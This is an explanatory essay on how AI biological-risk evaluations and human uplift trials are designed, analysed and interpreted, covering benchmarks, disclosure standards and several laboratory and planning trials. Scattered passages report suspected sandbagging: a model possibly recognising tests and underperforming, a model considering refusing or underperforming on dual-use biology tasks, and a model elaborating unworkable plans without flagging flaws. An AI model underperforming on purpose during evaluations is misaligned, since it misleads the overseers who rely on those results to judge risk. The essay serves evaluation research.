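Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies in June 2025 and concluded that the results were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons. One reason was that public benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models were quickly reaching top scores on nearly all of them. The VCT was and still is the main exception. Leading models now score far above experts on it but get nearly 40% of the questions wrong, so it can still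 separate better models from worse ones.

Ho and Berg also found that companies disclosed too little about many of their other tests for anyone to interpret the results. In Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the company's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, or 125%. The published report did not explain whether a score could go above 100%. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they ran such tests.

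Ho and Berg's last major criticism was that the tests barely covered the physical obstacles that sceptics consider most important, such as hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They were unsure how strong this objection is, because virologists do not seem to treat hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, since the evidence could not rule out the danger.

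SecureBio accepts much of this kind of criticism, but argues that tests have a definite place in a hierarchy of evidence. From weakest to strongest, its levels are:

1. Theoretical arguments, including interviews with experts and forecasts.
2. Tests of what models can do.
3. Trials in which people attempt real laboratory work with and without AI.
4. Actual attacks or near misses that involved AI.

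SecureBio compares tests of models to experiments on cells in drug development, which give more information than theory and cost less than trials in patients. It does not give striking chatbot conversations their own level in its ranking of evidence, because it thinks such demonstrations should communicate stronger evidence rather than replace it. A trial does not always outrank a test, since SecureBio says that recruiting 10 friends and renting a laboratory for a weekend would produce hardly more than an anecdote.

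This is a good defence of running the tests, but it doesn't establish how much uplift a given score implies. SecureBio proposes connecting the second and third levels. Researchers would record where participants in a laboratory trial got stuck and check whether the model made the same mistakes on a benchmark. They would also check whether differences between models in the trial matched differences in their benchmark scores. If so, a cheap benchmark could help estimate the uplift from the next model without another trial.

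SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift", after the immune measurements that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. But there are too few trials to calibrate them against. When SecureBio made the proposal, it judged only one laboratory trial large enough to use, and one trial can't establish how uplift changes as scores rise.

The relationship may not be smooth either. SecureBio points out that coding agents became popular suddenly once they were good enough for everyday software work. If biology has a similar turning point, nobody knows what score it corresponds to, so a few extra points on the VCT could matter very little or a great deal.

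### What can outsiders check?

Companies that test their own models have an incentive to find little danger, because a worrying result can oblige them to add safeguards. SecureBio can imagine a company suppressing a model's performance on a test of dangerous abilities while the model's underlying ability continued to grow. Outsiders therefore need enough information to judge the tests for themselves.

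STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists what a company should disclose, such as how it graded the answers and how human experts performed. Following the standard shows that a company reported its test well, but not that the test is good. A company could meet every criterion with a test that has little to do with weapons, and a very realistic test might do badly against the standard because its contents are too dangerous to publish.

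OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, separates the tests that inform its High and Critical ratings in biology from those it includes only for information. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that results fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose slightly on the Critical-level ones. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating, but worries that it may have recognised the tests and underperformed.

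Some newer tests come with useful detail. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them, but the sample is small. In another test, the model modified the DNA of harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. OpenAI says it has not yet decided what result on this test would indicate concerning uplift. Without such a threshold, even a full set of results would be hard to interpret.

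OpenAI disclosed much less about a more sensitive exercise, in which two experts in pandemic science sought ideas for new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. It published their overall verdict that the model showed weakness at this, but withheld the specific findings because they might endanger the public. The experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, so their verdict is weaker evidence about what an expert could get from the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also mentions three detailed threat scenarios that the company shared only with selected third parties.

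Independent testers can examine some of what the public can't. SecureBio had access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, chose its own methods, and published a review of its work against a transparency standard for outside assessments. But it had only four days after receiving the model before it gave OpenAI its preliminary findings, and 18 days before its final report. A determined user would have much longer to learn how to draw out the model's full abilities, so a low score from such a short assessment is less reliable than a high one.

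## How do uplift trials work, and what can their numbers mean?

An uplift trial gives the same task to two groups of people, lets only one group use the model, and compares the results. In most trials so far, participants have answered questions or written plans, so the results only show uplift on written tasks. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers set up the trial, and most trials have been too small to measure uplift precisely.

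### How the design can bias the result

Trial participants are rarely much like attackers. Zhang and colleagues mostly used in-person staff for the written tasks in their 2026 trial, and paid them by the hour with no bonus for correct answers. These participants had little reason to cheat, but also less reason to persist than a determined attacker would have. If a model helps most after hours of trial and error, a trial with unmotivated participants will underestimate uplift.

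In a small trial, random assignment can easily put the two or three most skilled people in the same group. Researchers can avoid this by having each person do some tasks with the model and others without it. But people may then use what they learned from the model on the tasks they do without it, which makes the measured uplift too small.

The control group should have whatever an attacker without the model would have. If researchers forbid control participants to ask questions on forums or write to specialists, the group will do too badly and the uplift will look too large. Hidden help from AI makes the uplift look too small, so Zhang and colleagues told control participants to search Google in a way that turned off its AI summaries. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, that it measures uplift relative to the tools of 2023, another baseline that no trial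 can recreate.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether people contributed anything or copied the model's answers.

A trial with the safeguards on measures what a user could get from the public model without bypassing them, while one with the safeguards removed comes closer to the worst case. Anthropic usually removes them, but because trials take a long time, it has often had to test an earlier version of the model than the one it releases. Even with its safeguards removed, a model may not show its full ability. Anthropic noticed that a version of Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of dual-use or harmful biology tasks, though Anthropic doubts that this changed its conclusions.

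Participants with little practice using a model will get less out of it than an attacker who has used it for months. Time limits can bias the result in either direction. A model that summarises in minutes what would take days to read gives its users a big advantage in a two-day trial, but perhaps very little over a year. A short trial may also end before people have learned to use the model well, which would understate the uplift.

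Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and those who have one may try harder because they expect to do well. Graders can be kept from knowing who had one, but they may guess from the writing. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people with models wrote responses that were about 38 words longer on average and had more step-by-step lists. Length and lists don't affect a multiple-choice score, but an expert might reward a plan for merely looking thorough.

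Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, because they think missing real uplift is worse than a false alarm. If researchers find no significant difference, they should check whether the uplift lies within limits they set in advance. Otherwise, a trial could seem reassuring merely because it was small. Researchers should also register the outcomes they will measure and their analysis plans before they start, so that they can't pick the most convenient result afterwards. Because these plans may be sensitive, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep a confidential register.

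### The first trials and the dispute over significance

In an exercise that RAND published in 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had an AI model. According to a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of earlier trials, the plans of teams with a model scored 6% lower for viability than those of the other teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only four to six teams in each condition, the exercise could also have missed quite a large effect. The teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

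OpenAI's trial the same year was bigger, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students averaged 0.25 points higher. Vaccaro and colleagues give an overall uplift ratio of 1.15. OpenAI reported that the gains were not statistically significant, but critics disputed how it reached that conclusion.

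The trial measured five outcomes (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and difficulty) for each of two groups, making ten comparisons. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If the model were useless and the ten comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant difference. OpenAI therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.5% for ten.

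Critics replied that such a strict standard is wrong for a safety test because it makes real uplift easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues agree that such corrections can hide real risks, and want researchers to publish the corrected and uncorrected results together. That seems right, but a more lenient standard would not have made the gains larger. No significance test can show whether an extra point out of ten is worthless to an attacker or removes the one mistake that would have ruined the attempt.

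Later trials used stronger models, more often removed the safeguards, and gave people days instead of hours. Some graders began to count the specific errors that would make a plan fail. But few developers ran such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), which compares seven developers, credits only Anthropic with one.

### Can novices with AI beat experts?

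In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a much broader trial, in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten of them, from mostly non-technical backgrounds such as English and film, answered the questions in six of the sets, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the computer-based projects, usually one each, either with models throughout or without them. Those working with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4.

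Novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet, or roughly 3.4 times as high. That is a big improvement for people with no training, but they still got more than four in five answers wrong. The researchers describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer.

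On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, and experts scored 31.0%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%. The comparison favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had only 15 to 30.

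The models often did better still without any human help. They scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, where novices using them scored 42.2%. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a measure for such cases:

S = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher)

An S above 1 means people and the model together do better than either alone. Here S is about 0.51 for molecular biology and 0.70 for LAB-Bench, so the novices failed to use much of the help available to them. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so an attacker who just copied the models' answers might get more from them than these participants did.

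The novices did outperform the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very hard questions, scoring 27.8% against the best model's 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that test online, so the result is weak evidence that the novices added anything to what the models could do alone.

On a long virology task, novices did about as well without models (58.2%) as with them (53.4%). Everyone had been given the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' advantage in finding the right source. If so, somebody who already knows what to read would gain less from a model. But only about 15 people did this task, and the researchers had left out part of the instructions by mistake. On the ABC-Bench screening task, neither group scored at all.

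Models also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. When participants said they were 100% sure, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without. An attacker that overconfident could waste months on a plan that would never work.

Perhaps the most alarming figure is that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. It comes from an automated reading of what participants wrote, and people can have difficulty without mentioning it. The same method found "LLM refusal" at least once for 22% of participants in the control condition, who had no model, which suggests that its labels are unreliable. Much of the material was also ordinary biology, which there was little reason for a model to refuse. Recording which requests the models refused would give better evidence on safeguards.

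The main accuracy result is much better supported, because it appeared on seven of the eight task sets. But only ten people answered most of the questions, which weakens it. Some participants had also tested language models before, so a typical beginner might get less help from the models.

### Anthropic's planning trials

In Anthropic's 2025 planning trials, Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded plans from groups of 8 to 10 people. Vaccaro and colleagues report that plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the control group's, a significant difference, while the ratio of 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant. They also list ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 from two trials of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Groups this small can easily produce such a gap between trials of the same model, so the ranking of similar models means little.

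Anthropic then tried a harder task with people who had biology PhDs but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would guarantee that the procedure failed. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives these averages:

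| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| People using Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| People using Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People using Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

In the figures that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high overall as a separate control group of 11. People using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six. But none of the protocols was complete, and even the best had two critical failures.

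Opus 4.6 looks worse than the older Opus 4.5 here, although Anthropic found it better at answering unusual biology questions (60.3% against 52.4%). The schedule could explain this, since the Opus 4.5 group spread its 16 hours over four days and the other groups over three, but chance could explain it just as well. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.5 is not much larger than Opus 4.5's lead over Opus 4.6.

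In another trial, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and they noticed that the model sometimes added detail to unworkable ideas without pointing out their problems. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the graders had to judge for themselves how much the model had contributed.

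In June 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. With only three people in the control group, one unusually weak participant could account for much of the difference.

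Anthropic found what it considered its strongest sign of expert-level help in a beneficial exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, which Anthropic took to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

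Six teams are too few to show that. If all six had been equally good, teams without a specialist would have taken the top two places one time in five. If specialists had a modest advantage, that result would have been less likely but still quite possible. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell their work from the others'. Every team in both exercises had a model, so neither exercise directly measured how much the model helped. Seven of nine participants in the later exercise said the task would have been impossible without the model. Their opinion is useful, but it can't replace a comparison with a control group.

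Anthropic also asks experts to rate how much a model helps them, from 0 (no more than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). For Mythos 5.1, the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, and another gave it a 0. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably can't replace the scarce specialists needed for a new weapon. But it criticises the company for relying on the subjective judgements of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and for not having outsiders check its conclusion. Ratings as far apart as 3 and 0 support the first criticism, since replacing one expert could change the result.

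### Why a plan's score is not its chance of success

A score of 80% means that a plan earned 80% of the available points, not that it has an 80% chance of working. In Anthropic's virology trial, a protocol could pass 17 of the 18 critical checks and still be certain to fail if somebody followed it exactly.

People using Mythos Preview passed about 76% of these checks on average. Suppose a writer had a 76% chance of passing each check, independently of the others. The chance of passing all 18 would be 0.76¹⁸, or about 0.7%. At 90% per check, which corresponds to the level Anthropic had set for a notable result, it would be 15%, and at 99% it would be 83%. Improving from 50% to 76% per check would therefore add less than one percentage point to the chance of a flawless protocol, while improving from 90% to 99% would add 68. Scores could rise a long way with little benefit to an attacker until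 they were nearly perfect.

A flawless protocol might still fail because, as Anthropic points out, the procedure is difficult even for experts to carry out. An attempt could also succeed despite a critical failure in the written protocol, because real attackers could notice that a step had gone wrong, work out why and try again. Finding out how often people recover from such errors takes a laboratory trial, such as the one that Active Site, a research organisation, ran with 153 novices in 2025.

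### Why a fourfold increase can be large or tiny

Even when a trial measures real success, a ratio discards scale. Both tasks in this invented example show fourfold uplift:

| | Very hard task | Easier task |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the model | 0.1% | 15% |
| Success with the model | 0.4% | 60% |
| Ratio of success rates | 4 | 4 |
| Odds ratio | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 3 | 450 |
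| People needed in each group | About 7,000 | About 25 |

The last row shows roughly how many participants a trial would need for a 95% chance of detecting the difference. Existing trials could detect the effect on the easier task but would almost certainly miss the one on the very hard task. On that task, researchers would probably report no significant uplift even though the model had quadrupled the chance of success.

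The absolute difference is more useful for estimating harm if we also know how many people will try. START's records suggest that there are nearly four plots a year in which people pursue biological weapons. If those plots had the success rates in the table and their number did not change, the model would add about one success every 83 years on the very hard task and nearly two a year on the easier one. Even a single success on the very hard task could matter a great deal if it started a pandemic.

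Ratios also have a ceiling that depends on the control group, which is why Anthropic's fivefold threshold for Claude Opus 4 was hard to interpret. Vaccaro and colleagues also give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. If scores stop at 100%, no model can reach a ratio of 5 when the control group scores more than 20%. A developer could make the same model look safer by choosing an easier task, which is a good reason to publish both groups' scores as well as the ratio.

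### Do novice trials study the wrong people?

Some biosecurity writers argue that as models improve, they should make some experts dangerous before any novices, because an expert knows what to ask, recognises a bad answer and can already do laboratory work. On this view, by the time novices succeeded in a trial, the warning would come too late. Past attackers fit this argument fairly well. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme included people with graduate training in science, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a biodefence researcher.

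There is some evidence that expertise helps people get more out of a model. The experts in OpenAI's 2024 trial gained more than the students, though the difference may have been due to chance. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview had the opposite impression, that it helped users most in the areas they knew least about. But one of them warned that people may be worse at noticing errors outside their own field.

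The usual reply is that there are far more novices. If a country had 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists, and the same tiny share of each group wanted to carry out an attack, there would be 1,000 malicious novices for every malicious biologist. If each novice had a 0.01% chance of success and each biologist 20%, biologists would account for two thirds of expected successes. If a model then raised those chances to 1% and 40%, novices would account for 96%.

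On these invented figures, experts pose the greater danger until novices overtake them. The critics are right that novice trials give poor early warning, but they still measure what could become the larger risk. People with partial training may be the most informative participants, because they have some laboratory skill but lack a particular piece of knowledge that a model could supply. Anthropic's biologists without a weapons background are close to this group.

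Trials with experts are hard to do well. Experts are expensive and few, and they differ so much that a small trial could easily end up with unequal groups, such as one with a researcher three years past a PhD and another with someone who had run a laboratory for 20 years. Researchers could instead compare each expert's performance on one task with the model and another without it. Half the experts would start with the model, so that practice did not favour either condition. But the two tasks would need to be equally difficult, and an expert might still learn something from the model on one that helped with the other.

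It is also unclear what would count as worrying uplift. Anthropic concedes that, read literally, its threshold for "significant help" to expert teams would already cover many models, because they make scientists more productive in general, as any good research tool does. Experts working with Mythos Preview consistently produced largely feasible plans for a catastrophe, whereas the biologists without a weapons background did not, but Anthropic notes that experts can find credible routes to such harm anyway. If the control group can already write a feasible plan, comparing success rates can show little uplift. Researchers would have to measure how much time the model saved, or how many specialists a team could do without, and nobody yet knows how to convert either into a change in the chance of an attack.

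## Why did the largest laboratory trial find no clear uplift?

The trial found no clear uplift mainly because so few people succeeded, with or without AI, that it could have detected only a large effect. The models of mid-2025 also gave beginners a lot of wrong advice. On at least one difficult task, bad plans seem to have stopped more people than poor manual technique did.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

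In the summer of 2025, Active Site brought 153 beginners into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and gave them tasks resembling the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the tasks combined did not produce anything dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

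The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and try each task as often as they liked. Nobody gave them instructions or explained the equipment, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

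The people who judged the participants' work did not know which group it came from. Couriers who took no part in the analysis mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over. The researchers changed some rules along the way, including lowering the pass mark for one task after the laboratory work had ended. But they fixed their analysis plan before they learned who had used models, so they could not have known which group these changes would favour.

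### What the researchers found

The planned main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates (the risk ratio) is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher rate.

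Active Site gives these success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was larger among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% compared with 62.5%, P = 0.025).

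The researchers had planned both comparisons, but two problems weaken the second. People who stay until the end of a trial are no longer a random sample of those who started. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests, which raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 19%. However, people with models grew their cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, which makes it more plausible that the models helped with this task.

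After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions are right. For the three core tasks together, the same method gave 1.32.

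Pooling results across tasks makes sense when each task has few successes. The researchers had not planned to do this, but three other versions of the calculation gave similar overall estimates, so the choice of method probably mattered little.

The researchers also split four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps. A larger share of the model group had got that far at every step except the last step of DNA assembly (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps rather than 21 of 22). These results are weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task must already have passed the first four, so a group that gets more people started can stay ahead at most later steps. For each task, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. A cruder measure of partial progress, which the researchers had planned in advance,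 also favoured the model group on every task except producing the virus.

### What could the trial have detected?

Before the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to complete the core tasks. If the effect were that large, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have a 90% chance of finding a significant difference, which is called its statistical power. But DNA assembly and virus production turned out to be much harder than the researchers' pilot work had suggested.

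A rough calculation shows what they could have detected instead. Suppose the true success rate was 6.6% without models and 20% with them:

1. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the groups would vary by chance, is √(0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 77), or about 5.4 percentage points.
2. The researchers used a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the observed gap has to exceed 1.645 standard errors, or about 8.8 points.
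3. The true gap is 13.4 points. That is 4.6 points, or about 0.85 standard errors, more than the test requires.
4. A normally distributed result falls less than 0.85 standard errors below its true value, or anywhere above it, about 80% of the time.

So the success rate in the model group would have had to triple, to about 20%, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real figure is probably slightly higher, because the exact test the researchers used is a little stricter. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a success rate of about 12%.

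An underpowered trial still provides some evidence, and likelihood ratios measure how much. Nobody knows the true success rate without models, so for each possible size of uplift, this calculation uses the rate that best fits both groups. If models make no difference, the observed result of four successes in one group and five in the other is about 2.6 times as probable as it would be if models doubled the success rate, about seven times as probable as if they tripled it, and nearly 40 times as probable as if they multiplied it by five.

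The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices fivefold uplift on this sequence of tasks, but it does little to rule out a doubling. Someone who initially thought no uplift and a doubling were equally likely should still put the chance of a doubling at about 28%.

### Four explanations

The lack of a clear effect has at least four possible explanations, and they predict different things.

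| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Beginners lacked hands-on skill | People with a sound plan still fail at the bench, and better models change little |
| Models gave wrong advice | People fail because they follow a bad plan, and better models help |
| People used the models badly | Skilled users do better, and more training helps |
| Too few people succeeded to measure an effect | Partial progress favours the model group, and a larger trial finds uplift |

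All four explanations could be true at once. So few people succeeded that the researchers could not measure a modest effect, but that does not explain why so many failed.

Some evidence supports the hands-on explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as one would expect if beginners mainly needed to watch somebody do the work. But the cell culture results are evidence against it. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, and models seemed to help most on that task. If missing hands-on skill were the main obstacle, cell culture should have been among the hardest tasks, because people usually learn it from a mentor and have to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy.

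Many participants made little use of what the models could do. They had a four-hour class on using AI before the trial and sent an average of 23 prompts a day during it, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the trial, argues that future participants should learn specific uses, such as sending a photograph of their cells and asking whether the cells look healthy, which seems worth trying.

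People in the trial who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people used the models badly, because the amount of use is a poor measure of skill, and people whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them grew more confident that models would have helped. DNA assembly may be part of the reason. Participants needed the models to analyse genetic sequences so they could choose the right pieces, and the models often got this wrong. People with models asked for materials sooner than the others, but chose the right ones about as often.

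### What the transcripts showed

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis that used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to separate bad plans from bad bench work. They focused on DNA assembly, where participants had to choose pieces of DNA that would fit together and a suitable method for joining them before doing any laboratory work.

Many people in the model group requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and the notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. The original coding still counted them as having requested the right materials, along with everyone else who had, for a total of 56 of the 60 people who requested any. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) went on to succeed, so the coding made it look as if most people had known what to do and failed at the lab work.

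Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded each person by what they actually used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, about twice the original figure.

The 77 people in the model group therefore divide as follows:

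| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used an approach that could not have worked | 31 |
| Used a workable approach but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

More people failed with an unworkable plan than with a workable one, so a lack of hands-on skill is unlikely to explain nearly all the failures. Hands-on skill still mattered, since most people with a workable plan failed too.

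If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, the model group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. Its success rate would have been 32%, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose a workable approach may have been more careful or more able. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed the hands-on step anyway, so they say only that its success rate could be as high as 41%.

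A wrong choice also doesn't prove that a model caused it. Some participants may have ignored good advice or given the model too little information. The researchers found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes that 2025 models had made. The older models also performed much worse when prompts were badly written. So wrong advice and poor use are partly the same problem, because a better model can give a useful answer to a badly worded question.

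These tests support the prediction that a repeat of the trial with current models would find more uplift, but they don't establish it. They measured the quality of the advice, and no beginner used the improved advice in a laboratory. The researchers also picked a step on which they expected models to be able to answer correctly, partly because its outcome was easy to check. Models may have improved less at helping with problems that a beginner can't easily describe or photograph.

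### Smaller and less complete evidence

The other laboratory results are too limited to settle the question. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, none of whom had laboratory experience. They attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria, five with the internet and OpenAI's o1 model and five with only the internet.

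On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The paper gives the total for the group without the model as three, but describes only two successes.

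The researchers' observations are more useful than their numbers. In preparatory work with a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, the model kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. A multiple-choice test would not reveal either problem.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend letting people attempt each stage of a procedure even if they failed the one before. Active Site required participants to keep cells alive before they could try to produce the virus. More of the model group grew cells, so its lead in virus production may be partly because more of its members got to try.

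The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also studied novices in laboratories, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes its conclusion that they can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model. That success shows uplift only if people without a model do worse, and some of Active Site's internet-only participants succeeded at every task.

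UK AISI's best-known figure, from its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check its scoring, but those tests don't show that the non-experts could have carried out the protocols. It said it hoped to publish more of its laboratory findings.

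### What experts expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecasts were for 12% of participants to complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. Only four people in the model group completed the tasks, compared with the roughly 21 that the 27% forecast implied.

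Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, with median forecasts of 8% without a model and 16% with one. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the virologists' medians imply that models would raise success by a factor of only 1.3, close to the pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists may therefore have misjudged beginners' ability more than the effect of AI.

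The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about two thirds under Bayes' rule. Thirty people did not change their estimates, and nine raised them.

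A small change seems right because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and better-informed novices would account for only part of either. The trial also provided no evidence about experts or later models.

Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters about future trials. Their median forecast of the model group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If they assumed that a repeat would find 25% success with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. The reanalysis, which came later, gives some reason to think that 7% is too low, since it suggests that newer models have overcome one of the obstacles that stopped people in 2025.

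### How to run the next one

METR, an AI evaluation organisation that helped run Active Site's trial, counts four new leading models released during the trial. It proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. If a trial found a problem, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. METR recognises that this would not work for a model that anybody can download, because the company could no longer control it.

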